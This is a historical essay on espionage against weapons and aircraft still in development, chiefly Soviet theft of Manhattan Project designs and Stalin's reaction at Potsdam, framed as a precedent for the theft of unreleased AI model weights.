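# Weapon and aircraft designs stolen before they entered service, and what they show about stolen AI models

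## What counts as stealing a design before it enters service?

On 24 July 1945, during the Potsdam Conference, US President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Soviet spies had already reported on the atomic bomb, and Stalin had known of the project three years before Truman did, according to the US Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*. By Truman's account in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note* on the exchange, Stalin showed no special interest, and Truman concluded that he had not understood.

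Soviet spying on the atomic bomb is the best-known example of a state stealing a design that another country was still developing. Soviet intelligence also obtained early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb and, later, papers on Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, while Soviet engineers were building a rival, the Tu-144. American officials blame China for stealing data on the F-22 and the F-35, two stealth fighters (aircraft that are hard to see on radar). People now argue mostly about how much the thieves gained, and few dispute that the thefts took place.

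Theft here means that a state's agents obtain design information without the owner's consent, whether through a recruited scientist, a bribed engineer or a computer intrusion. Buying a licence or taking apart a captured machine does not count. Entry into service is the date on which an air force, army or airline first declares a weapon or aircraft ready for regular use. Before then, the owner's engineers are still finding out whether the design works, so a thief may copy something they are about to change or abandon. The date is not always clear, as when the United States dropped its first atomic bombs within weeks of the first test, without the usual declaration.

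### From concept to service

A weapon or aircraft passes through roughly five stages: concept, worked-out design, tested prototype, production and service. In practice the stages overlap, and production often starts while tests are still revealing faults. The design documents grow as the programme advances. *MIL-STD-31000 Technical Data Packages in Acquisition* (Windham, 2024), a US Army briefing on the American military standard for these documents, divides them into three levels and ties each level to the milestones at which the Pentagon decides whether a programme may continue.

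At Windham's conceptual level, a design consists of simple sketches or models, artist's renderings and basic text. A thief learns that a rival's experts think the machine is possible, that their government is paying for it, and which approach they favour. This can be very useful to a government that is still undecided, but it can also mislead, because nobody has checked the idea. The "classical Super", the early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, relied on heat from an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. It proved unworkable, so even an accurate stolen copy would have contained the mistake.

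Once engineers have worked out a design, a thief can take dimensions, materials and the calculations behind them. Windham calls this level of documentation developmental. The documents are good enough to analyse one specific approach, make prototypes and support limited production "by, or with assistance from, the original design activity". That last condition is a problem for a thief, who can't ask the designers about an ambiguous drawing as the owner's workshop can.

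The American standard puts the tested prototype at the same developmental level, but its test results make it more useful to a thief. They show which version failed and by how much, so a team that has them can skip months of experiments. They also settle the largest doubt, which is whether the machine works. Even a detailed drawing from before the test leaves that question open.

The design documents become complete in production. At Windham's product level, they define the item "to the extent necessary for a competent manufacturer to produce an item". *What is a Technical Data Package (TDP)?*, a guide from the DAU, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, similarly describes full-scale production by the original designers or any other capable manufacturer. Production also spreads copies of the drawings among subcontractors, each with its own staff and security.

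Once an aircraft enters service, a thief can learn about it from more than the drawings. Mechanics have manuals, pilots have experience, foreign customers may have the aircraft itself, and crashes leave wreckage. A thief who waits therefore gets better information, but about a machine its owner is already using. Stealing the design earlier provides worse information but possibly a longer head start, and much of the disagreement over the historical cases is about how that trade-off turned out.

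### Design packages and tacit knowledge

A design package is the set of documents needed to build a machine: drawings, material specifications, tooling instructions and test results. The American military's nearest equivalent is the technical data package. According to the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages arms sales to foreign governments, such a package normally includes enough design and manufacturing information to build the item, or a modification of one of its components.

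Windham says the package exists to define the item, and he lists the idea that it exists for manufacturing as a common myth. The drawing gives a part's size and permitted error, and mostly leaves the factory to decide how to achieve them. But the package may describe processes on which performance depends, and it can include designs for special tools and inspection equipment. It may not repeat what another published specification already contains, so it refers to that specification instead. A factory that uses different national standards, alloys and gauges therefore has to convert some of the specifications before it cuts any metal.

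The form of the stolen copy also matters. Drawings used to be on paper, and the paper was the master. Modern packages often consist of three-dimensional computer models, and Windham separates the master file, where every change must originate, from copies that engineers derive from it. He also separates validated data, which a factory can build to and inspect against, from reference data, which carries no such assurance. A hacker may take any of these, and readers can learn little about which from a report of how many gigabytes were stolen.

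Even a complete and validated package leaves out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A bread recipe, for example, gives the flour, water, time and oven temperature, but a beginner with the recipe does not know how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. An experienced baker knows, but will probably fail to explain it, so the beginner learns by spoiling some loaves or by standing next to the baker.

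The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons. They define explicit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as information that people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they drew on the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that if weapon design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented". Reviving them would be partly reinvention, even if the old documents survived.

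A thief who has the papers but none of the people is in a similar position, though this extends an argument they already hedge, and it is hard to say how far the extension holds. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is to the spread of nuclear weapons. He begins with an incomplete list of what a state needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, processing plants, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. A shortage of any of these could explain why a country with stolen drawings makes slow progress, and from outside it can look much the same as a shortage of skill.

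### Three ways to measure a theft

Three intervals make the cases comparable. Time saved is how much later the thief would have had the machine without the theft. Time to use runs from when the thief receives the stolen material to the first test or flight of a machine that uses it. Time to discovery runs from the first theft to when the victim learns of it.

Time to use and time to discovery are each the gap between two dates, which historians can look for. Time saved can only be estimated, because one of its dates is when the thief would have reached the same point without the theft. That estimate depends on what else was delaying the thief.

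Suppose a country needs five years to design a bomb and four years to produce the fissile material, the uranium-235 or plutonium-239 that sustains the chain reaction. If it works on both at once, it has a bomb after five years. If its spies deliver a design that cuts the design work to two years, the country still has to wait four years for the material. The theft saves three years of design work but brings the bomb forward by only one. If the material had also needed five years, the theft would have saved no time, although it might have saved money and reduced the risk of failure.

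The time saved by a theft is harder to estimate in real cases, because a country without spies still learns from open publications and from news that another country's weapon works. An estimate has to subtract the time saved by that knowledge. Intelligence officers also have reason to overstate the figure, and the engineers who built the machine have reason to understate it. A theft can even delay a program if the thief's engineers spend years on a stolen idea that turns out to be wrong.

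Using a stolen design quickly doesn't necessarily mean the theft saved much time. A team that has almost finished its own design may test a machine with stolen parts within months of the theft, but have saved only those months. It is also often unclear when to start counting, because spies tend to deliver material in batches over several years and the useful page may have come late.

Time to discovery is hard to measure. Victims often suspect a leak long before they can prove one, and a counter-intelligence service may know of a theft that the aircraft's designers have never heard about. A list of cases can include only thefts that somebody discovered, so every average leaves out the thefts that nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest times to discovery. The interval matters because a victim that does not know about a theft cannot change the design, close the leak or revise its estimate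 of when a rival will catch up.

### The cases

| Case | What the thief took | Stage at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Manhattan Project papers, including a description of the implosion bomb, which squeezes a plutonium core with explosives | Mostly worked-out design, before the first test in July 1945 |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Ideas for the classical Super | Concept |
| Soviet Tu-144 airliner | Technical documents on Concorde | Worked-out design and prototype |
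| Israeli copy of the French Mirage fighter (contrast case) | Plans from Switzerland, which built the Mirage under licence | In service with several air forces |
| Chinese stealth fighters: F-35 data | Computer files on the aircraft and its systems | Prototype tests and early production |
| Chinese stealth fighters: F-22 data | Computer files on the aircraft | In service from 2005, before some of the known thefts |

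The table includes the Mirage as a contrast because the aircraft was already in service. Several air forces were flying it, including Israel's, so the Israelis knew from their own pilots that it worked and what it could do, but they still had to build it. A Soviet physicist reading about an untested bomb in 1945 could not be sure that the report was true or that the bomb would explode. The F-22 case covers periods both before and after the aircraft entered service. The US Air Force declared it ready in 2005, and anything intruders copied after that belonged to an aircraft in regular use, which makes that part of the case more like the Mirage than the bomb.

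### Why the question has come back

Interest in these precedents now comes from the possible theft of AI model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until a model performs well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing the model's knowledge. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access. An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained and tests or uses internally but has not offered to the public, which makes it roughly equivalent to an aircraft prototype. Weights attract thieves because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading model of the time, and an estimate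 of under half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens, about 750 words. Besides computing power, the thief would need only the architecture, the model's basic structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. The weights do not contain all the developer's know-how for making better models, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes as scattered through code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to reach their weights illegally, and warned that one such theft could wipe out the American lead over China. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, by the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper, adds that few cases of stolen weights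 are known. OpenAI and Anthropic have many times reported distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs without access to the weights.

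## What did Soviet spies take from the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its basic science was widely known. Chemists in Germany had discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in 1938, and physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might follow. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014), the only secrets were the bombs' specifications, materials and inner workings. Soviet spies sought these and the designs of the plants that produced the fissile material. Most of the project's money went to those plants.

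### Two metals and two bombs

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Ordinary uranium can't sustain this chain reaction in a bomb, because more than 99% of its atoms are uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A bomb builder therefore has to separate the uranium-235, which is chemically identical to the rest, or make plutonium in a reactor. The Americans separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

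A small or spread-out piece of either metal does not explode, because too many neutrons escape through its surface. A bomb carries the metal in an arrangement that cannot explode, then changes that arrangement very quickly. The gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. The implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze its plutonium core from every side. This makes the core denser, so each neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus before it escapes.

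Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, first hoped to use a gun for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240, a form whose nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun, these neutrons would start the reaction while the pieces were still closing, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little force. Implosion was fast enough, but an uneven blast makes the core bulge instead of shrinking. The laboratory had to develop explosive charges called lenses to even out the blast, and a circuit to fire all the detonators together. It tested the result on 16 July 1945. A country could not make a bomb from plutonium without an implosion design, so this was the most valuable design work at Los Alamos.

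### Three accounts from Los Alamos

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of Soviet records. American codebreakers in the Venona project deciphered some of the cables between Moscow and its officers in the United States, and the US government released the results in 1995. In the 1990s Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist, copied long extracts by hand from the KGB's files, including the one on the atomic project. One of his notebooks, *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* (Vassiliev, 2007), gives dates for many of the deliveries. The notebooks are his own notes from the files, though, and his access was limited, according to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*. They also contain little about spies who worked only for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

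Klaus Fuchs, a German communist refugee and theoretical physicist, gave the Soviets more than any other Manhattan Project spy. The GRU recruited him in Britain in August 1941. The British sent him to New York in late 1943, and the KGB took him over. In New York he worked on the gaseous diffusion plant, in which uranium gas seeps through porous barriers and the slightly lighter uranium-235 gets through a little faster. He developed the theory of the plant's control system (Carr 2020, *Oscar Seborer*). By late February 1944 he had handed over some of his own work, and in March he brought 50 pages and promised production drawings.

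That August Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, and the KGB lost contact with him. Its New York officers learned only in November, through his sister, that he had not gone back to England. His courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, met him again in February 1945 and collected working notes. Fuchs turned down $1,000. In early June he gave Gold "a large number of materials, including the actual design of 'I,'" according to Vassiliev's notes. The only likely meaning of "I" here is the implosion bomb, though the same passage also uses it for the test site. Fuchs also told Gold that the test would take place around 10 July. At their September meeting he gave Gold American production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium, and ideas for improved bombs, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. He also reported on early hydrogen bomb ideas.

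Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old Harvard physics graduate who worked on the plutonium bomb, volunteered information to the Soviet Union. On leave in New York in October 1944, he asked the director of a Soviet film company whom he could talk to about an important military matter, and the director sent him to a journalist at a Russian-language newspaper. Hall gave the journalist a written report on Los Alamos that ended with a list of its physicists. By the journalist's account, Hall described the weapon as "a kind of cannon within a bomb", which sounds like the gun-type design, and offered to find out more about its structure, although that was not his division's work.

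Hall's next report came in the spring of 1945. His friend Saville Sax met him in New Mexico, copied his notes onto newspaper in milk, which works as invisible ink, and burned the original. The KGB officer who developed the copy in New York could not read some of the words, but the station called the material very valuable. An account published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, describes Hall's data on implosion as less detailed than Fuchs's but an important supplement and confirmation.

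David Greenglass learned about the bomb as an army machinist, and Carr writes that he knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how they were cast. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a group of spies in New York and recruited him at the end of 1944 through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. The KGB's list of Greenglass's material includes a floor plan of the laboratory with five sketches, 33 pages on the uranium bomb that the KGB rated highly valuable, and a 22-page description of the atomic bomb.

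Greenglass also supplied physical objects. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, report that he machined models of the implosion lens and gave the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism. Rosenberg told the KGB in 1948 that Greenglass had kept a little plutonium in a lead box for some time, then thrown it into a river on Rosenberg's instructions. In December that year the KGB sent Moscow a sample of uranium-238 from Greenglass. It can't have been much use, because uranium-238 is the common form of uranium and can't sustain a chain reaction.

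KGB headquarters knew very little about the Los Alamos laboratory when Greenglass agreed to help. On 21 December 1944 it sent its New York station a list of questions for him about "Camp-2", its code name for the laboratory, including one about work "in Los Alamos, 40 miles from Camp-2". Headquarters evidently thought these were two places.

### Why a second source mattered

Moscow had good reason to doubt any single report. In 1942 an informant in New York passed on a chemist's claims that Germany was far ahead and that the bomb's effects might reach hundreds of miles. Moscow replied that the American work was real but that the report exaggerated what the Americans had achieved. A volunteer might also be part of a police trap. The journalist who met Hall in 1944 feared a raid on his home, and his wife went out to check the street for anything suspicious.

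Genuine information could also pick up errors on its way to Moscow. In July 1944 Moscow complained that whoever retyped the spies' papers in New York was badly distorting the most ordinary English words, though it conceded that Fuchs's handwriting was hard to read. One wrong figure in a bomb design could delay the Soviet engineers by months. A second account, from someone else's notes, gave them a chance to find the error.

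Fuchs and Hall had come to Soviet intelligence separately, years apart, and apparently did not know about each other. On 4 July 1945, Soviet intelligence in New York sent Moscow technical information on the first bomb from Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, and said that the three reports mostly "mutually overlap". The overlap was strong evidence that Los Alamos was really building this design, but weaker evidence that the bomb would explode, because all three men worked in the same laboratory and any mistake by its scientists could have appeared in each report.

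### Plants, production figures and samples

Several spies supplied documents on how to make the fissile material. Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, worked on the same diffusion plant as Fuchs, and in February 1944 he provided an assembly blueprint for one section of it. KGB files say the service was then using him, through Rosenberg, "without his knowledge". He almost certainly knew that someone wanted the blueprint, but he may not have known who.

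A year later McNutt turned down a job at Oak Ridge, where the KGB badly wanted a source. He wanted to keep his comfortable New York flat, and he had put $20,000 into a summer hotel that he ran himself. Moscow was willing to make up the money, but he stayed in New York. In May 1945 he delivered a plan of the equipment in one of the plant's buildings, with four pages of blueprints.

Much of the information about American plants and reactors reached Moscow through London, because the Allies exchanged reports. John Cairncross supplied the first British documents on the project at the end of 1941. In November 1944 KGB headquarters noted that it was getting most of its information on the American project from its London station. The Austrian scientist Engelbert Broda, who worked in a British laboratory in Cambridge, gave the KGB an American design for an experimental reactor in March 1944 and told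 his contact that it contained everything needed to build one. That summer a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent Broda his key to the library where the laboratory kept its atomic reports, and the KGB had the key copied. By June 1945 a secretary at a British metals association, code-named Tina, had supplied more than 35 reports and a file of scientists' letters.

Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, the Canadian branch of the project, worked for the GRU. In August 1945 he handed over samples of enriched uranium and of uranium-233, another fissile isotope. The samples were far too small for a bomb, but chemists could use them to check their own measurements. He also passed on estimates of how much uranium-235 and plutonium the Americans were producing, and supplied a written report. In his 1946 confession he said that the Allies had since published, or were about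 to publish, most of the information in the report.

### The two least certain cases

The US Army drafted George Koval, a GRU agent with American citizenship, and sent him to Oak Ridge in 1944. He worked in radiation safety, which gave him a reason to visit many parts of the site. In 1945 he moved to Dayton, Ohio, where the project produced polonium for the device that releases the first neutrons in an implosion bomb. In 2007, after Koval's death, Vladimir Putin made him a Hero of the Russian Federation, and the Kremlin credited him with speeding up the Soviet bomb. His reports are not public in the way Vassiliev's extracts are, so historians know much more about where he worked than about what he sent. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York flat of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on Oak Ridge experiments. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from Koval or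 from another soldier at Oak Ridge, Oscar Seborer.

Seborer was an electrical engineering student whom the army moved from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos in December 1944. In 2019, Klehr and Haynes identified him as the spy code-named Godsend in KGB files. Their main source is Isidore Needleman, a lawyer with long ties to Soviet intelligence, who confided in a friend in 1955 without knowing that the friend was an FBI informant. Needleman wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. However, a 1947 KGB message describes Seborer's group as having "hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest that he may have given more to the GRU before the KGB took over the group, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Soviet Union awarded him the Order of the Red Star in 1964, according to a post on a Russian web forum after his death.

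Carr inferred from Seborer's jobs what he could have known. Seborer's group at Los Alamos built the circuit that fired the detonators, and the laboratory lent him to the team preparing to measure the July test. He was a technician, and under the laboratory's rules technicians received only the information they needed for their work. Carr rejects a New York Times suggestion that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies, and judges his access similar to Greenglass's. Carr's view seems the better one, but it is an estimate of what Seborer could have taken, and no document records what he actually took.

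### How much, and by when

According to a KGB plan from the autumn of 1945, Laboratory No. 2, the Soviet atomic institute, had up to 3,000 pages of the service's material, which its scientists had barely used. The total must be higher, since this figure leaves out the GRU's papers and everything that came later. The total was still less than KGB officers wanted. In March 1945 the New York station wrote that its atomic sources could not provide everything the country needed, and that it should aim for at least as much good material as it had on aircraft and radar.

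The main dated deliveries of 1945 fall on both sides of the test:

| Date in 1945 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 23 February | Fuchs gives Gold working notes from Los Alamos |
| 8 May | McNutt delivers plans of a diffusion plant building |
| By 11 May | Hall's notes, copied in milk, reach New York |
| 11 June | Gold delivers the June material from Fuchs and Greenglass to the KGB |
| **16 July** | **The Americans test the implosion bomb** |
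| **6 August** | **The Americans drop the uranium bomb on Hiroshima** |
| August | Nunn May hands over his uranium samples |
| 19 September | Fuchs gives Gold further reports, with production rates |
| 20 September | Greenglass sends more material through Rosenberg |
| October | Beria, head of the Soviet project, receives a detailed plan of the implosion bomb |

The KGB's New York station therefore had the implosion design about five weeks before it was tested. But Vassiliev's notes record no new delivery from Los Alamos between 11 June and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the spies did not quickly report how the test had gone. Hall had postponed a meeting with his courier until 18 August, and Gold was not due to see Fuchs again until September. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Moscow was still asking its New York station whether it had heard anything about the test. Soviet intelligence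 learned the details of the Hiroshima explosion from an American press conference.

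## Did knowing about the bomb in advance help Stalin at Potsdam?

The Potsdam Conference gave Stalin a chance to profit from the stolen information years before his engineers could build anything with it. From 17 July to 2 August 1945, American, British and Soviet leaders met outside Berlin to discuss the future of Germany and Poland and the end of the war with Japan, which the Soviet Union had promised to join. Truman hoped that the bomb would strengthen his negotiating position. Stalin already knew about it, so the news shocked him less than it might have. But his advance knowledge seems to have gained him little, because he had not treated the weapon as very important until Hiroshima.

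### The message about the test

In early July 1945 Vsevolod Merkulov, who ran the intelligence service that later became the KGB, wrote an urgent letter to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief. The published translation, the National Security Archive's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), is dated 10 July, though the typing office printed it on the 6th. Citing several reliable agents, Merkulov reported that the Americans expected to test their first atomic bomb on 10 July. He described the bomb's construction, listed American stocks of uranium-235 and plutonium, and estimated the bomb's force at 5,000 tons of TNT, a third or less of the 15,000 to 20,000 tons that the test produced.

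We can't be sure that Stalin heard about this letter. Beria acknowledged receiving an earlier one about the American bomb, Merkulov (1944). The published copy of the July letter has no signature. Its editors think it "quite possible" that Beria passed the news to Stalin before Stalin left Moscow for Potsdam on the afternoon of 16 July. Their indirect evidence is that the original is missing from Beria's papers, as it would be if he had handed it over. But nobody had searched Stalin's papers for it when they wrote, and letters go missing for other reasons. It would still be surprising if Beria had kept such urgent news from Stalin just before Stalin's meeting with Truman.

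The test took place on the day Stalin left for Potsdam. Truman received a first message about it that day and a full report on 21 July. According to the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa in *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2023), Soviet intelligence did not know that the test had succeeded. So Stalin had at most a forecast of the test when he arrived, and its predicted date had already passed.

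### The exchange of 24 July

The Americans disagreed about whether to tell Stalin about the bomb. James Byrnes, the new secretary of state, at first wanted to tell him nothing, according to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Much Did Stalin Know?* Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned that the Allies would trust each other less if the Americans used the bomb soon after a conference without having mentioned it there. Truman and Churchill resisted telling Stalin until they heard about the test. Churchill then wanted to use the bomb as an argument in the negotiations. Byrnes still worried that Stalin would join the war against Japan sooner if he understood the bomb's potential. By Byrnes's own account in 1958, quoted by the July letter's editors, this was why the Americans decided to mention it only in passing, at the end of a session.

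Truman told Stalin about the new weapon on the evening of 24 July. No official record of the conversation exists, so historians depend on memoirs, several of which the Office of the Historian prints side by side. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and that Stalin hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Byrnes, who heard about the exchange from Truman soon afterwards, wrote that Truman announced a new bomb far more destructive than any other and said the Americans planned to use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. From Byrnes's wording, Stalin would have learned that the weapon was a bomb and that an attack was close, but the "new weapon" in Truman's account could have been almost anything.

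The witnesses do not even agree on who was there. Byrnes recalled in 1958 that the American interpreter, Charles Bohlen, went over to Stalin with Truman. Bohlen wrote that Truman told him to stay behind, so that the moment would not look important, and that Stalin's interpreter translated. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, remembered taking part, though nobody else noticed him. Bohlen is probably right that he stayed behind, since he remembered the reason Truman gave him.

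Stalin's calm convinced most of the Westerners that he had not understood the importance of what Truman told him. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin looked delighted, and Truman told Churchill afterwards that Stalin "never asked a question". Byrnes expected questions the next day, but none came. In his 1947 memoirs he supposed that the Russians, who kept their own new weapons secret, thought it improper to ask about other people's. Bohlen also wondered whether Stalin had understood, and later blamed himself for underestimating him. Truman never changed his mind, and said in 1959 that Stalin had known "no more about it than the man in the moon".

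Molotov and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet commander, recalled that Stalin had understood Truman's remark and hidden that he did. Molotov thought Truman wanted to shock them, and Zhukov called the remark political blackmail. Both men told the story long afterwards, and it suited them to say that the Americans had not fooled the Soviet side. But the Soviet archives support their main point.

### What Stalin understood

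Stalin knew about the American project, because his intelligence services had been reporting on it since the autumn of 1941. He probably also knew that a test was due in July. If so, Truman's remark, two weeks after the date in Merkulov's letter, would have told him that the test had worked, which his spies had not reported. On the day after Hiroshima, Molotov told Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, that the Americans could keep a secret when they wanted to, with what Harriman called "something like a smirk". Harriman concluded that only the success of the test could have surprised the Soviet leaders. Hasegawa adds that Stalin was angry on the evening of 24 July because his intelligence service had failed to detect the test. His anger makes more sense if he had been expecting one.

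It is harder to tell whether Stalin understood what the bomb would mean for warfare and for his dealings with the United States. Merkulov's low estimate of its force would not have helped him. Zhukov remembered Stalin telling Molotov that evening that they must talk to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, about speeding up the work. Hasegawa goes further, writing that Stalin gave his scientists the order that same night. Gordin concludes that Truman, who had hoped to hold the Soviet project back, appears to have accelerated it. If so, Stalin understood much of the bomb's importance at Potsdam. But talking to Kurchatov took little effort, and Stalin did not reorganise the project until four weeks later, after Hiroshima.

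### Did the Americans lose the advantage of surprise?

Truman had delayed the conference until mid-July, hoping that his scientists would first prove that the bomb worked, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Potsdam* (2016). After the detailed report on the test arrived, Stimson described him as "pepped up". A leader who learned only at Potsdam that his rival had such a weapon, and that he had nothing like it, might have made concessions or at least asked anxious questions, but Stalin asked none. The argument that espionage cost the Americans a surprise rests on this composure, which some writers think lasted. E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic?*, an essay for the eightieth anniversary of the bombings, describes Soviet leaders as "hardly intimidated" even by the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

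Stalin's composure at Potsdam is weak evidence that knowing about the bomb in advance helped him. Truman deliberately made his remark sound unimportant, so Stalin would probably have stayed calm even if he had known nothing, and Truman and Byrnes thought he did know nothing. Truman did not attach a demand to the news in any of the accounts, so nobody at Potsdam found out whether Stalin would have given way to an open threat, with or without his spies' reports.

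The bomb changed how the Americans behaved at the conference, and knowing about it in advance did not protect Stalin from this. After the test, Truman needed Soviet help against Japan much less, and he and his advisers were no longer sure they wanted it, according to OSTI's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb*. Hasegawa argues that Stalin wanted the Allies to ask him to join the war so that he had grounds for breaking the neutrality pact the Soviet Union still had with Japan. He expected to sign a joint ultimatum to Japan at Potsdam.

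The Americans drafted the Potsdam Proclamation, the ultimatum to Japan, without Stalin. Byrnes gave the Soviet delegation the text on 26 July, a few hours before its official release. Molotov asked for a delay so that the Soviet side could offer its own draft, but the press already had the American one. On 29 July he proposed that Truman invite Stalin to sign, and Truman refused. Truman later explained that he saw the proposal as an attempt to make Soviet entry into the war look like the decisive factor in the victory.

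### Wartime neglect and the decree of August 1945

By the time of Potsdam, Stalin had had several years to act on his spies' reports. By 1942 Soviet intelligence had obtained a British scientific committee's report that judged a bomb feasible, along with information about a German nuclear project. A New York Review of Books review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the historian David Holloway, notes that resuming nuclear research was not an easy decision while the German army was advancing into the country. The State Defence Committee made a modest start on 28 September 1942, when it ordered the Academy of Sciences to set up a special laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

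Beria's suspicion of the intelligence also held the work back. According to The Independent's review of Holloway's book, a former KGB officer testified that Beria feared a Western trick to make Moscow waste money and materials. Beria once warned one of his advisers that they would all end up "in the cellar" if the reports proved false. This is one officer's recollection, but it would help explain why Soviet scientists had barely used the KGB's 3,000 pages by the autumn of 1945. In *Stalin and Intelligence*, Holloway argues that Stalin deliberately kept his distance from his spies' reports both on the bomb and before the German invasion of June 1941, for which he failed to prepare.

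This caution was reasonable in 1942, when nobody had exploded an atomic bomb and the Soviet Union might still have lost the war. It is harder to defend by June 1945, when Germany had surrendered and separate spies at Los Alamos were describing the same weapon. Even then, Stalin did not give the project top priority for resources. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, he ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima alerted him to the bomb's strategic importance. Gordin gives more weight than Holloway to Truman's remark two weeks before Hiroshima.

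The documents fit Holloway's dating better. On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed the order published by the Wilson Center as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). It created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria, with authority over everything from the search for uranium to the production of a bomb. A new directorate would run the laboratories and factories and have its own line in the state budget. Within ten days the committee had to recommend which existing institutes and factories the directorate should take over. No other organisation could interfere in this work or ask about it without special permission.

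In the decree, Stalin also told Beria to organise foreign intelligence work to get fuller information about the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and put him in charge of what both the KGB and military intelligence did in this field. Beria had suspected that the stolen papers were a trick, but now that he had to deliver a bomb, he had much more reason to use them.

### The attack on Japan

According to Hasegawa, Soviet preparations for war with Japan began in earnest in October 1944, well before the bomb existed. At the Yalta Conference in February 1945, Roosevelt promised Stalin railways and ports in Manchuria, southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands in return for joining the war. Stalin did not expect to get these by diplomacy alone, so he needed his army to reach them before Japan surrendered. By July he had promised to attack by 15 August.

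Hasegawa thinks Hiroshima upset this plan because Stalin had not expected the Americans to use the bomb so quickly. Stalin met many officials on 5 August, but his appointment book for the 6th is blank, and Hasegawa suspects he was in deep shock and feared that Japan would surrender at once. On 7 August the Japanese ambassador asked to see Molotov, still hoping that the Soviet Union would mediate. Stalin concluded that Japan was still fighting and brought the attack forward by 48 hours, to midnight on 8–9 August, Far Eastern time.

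The change of date is stronger evidence that the bomb hurried Stalin than an empty page, which can't show what he felt. But it moved the invasion by only two days, after months of preparation. Hasegawa also argues that a race between the bomb and the Soviet attack began in earnest on 29 July, when Truman refused to let Stalin sign the proclamation. Yet in his account, Stalin changed the date only after Hiroshima. If the spies' reports had made clear to Stalin how soon the bomb might end the war, he had good reason to change it before then.

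Other historians accept parts of this account. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway agrees that Soviet leaders expected the war to end quickly, and says they saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. In *Jockeying for Position in the Postwar World*, he traces their motives for fighting Japan to the old rivalry between the two countries, which would have existed without the bomb. Gordin focuses more on how Truman's remark affected the Soviet bomb project than on the timing of the invasion.

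In *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, Frank finds it convincing that Stalin would never have let the war end before his troops could attack. But he rejects Hasegawa's claim that Truman and Byrnes worded the proclamation so that Japan would refuse it, letting them use the bomb and end the war before the Soviets entered. Frank calls this a weak inference at best and thinks intercepted Japanese messages explain the wording better. Another critic, Sadao Asada, questioned whether Truman and Stalin were racing at all, and Hasegawa tries to answer him in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*. Stalin could have been hurrying even if Truman was not racing him, so the evidence for the 48-hour change does not settle what the Americans intended.

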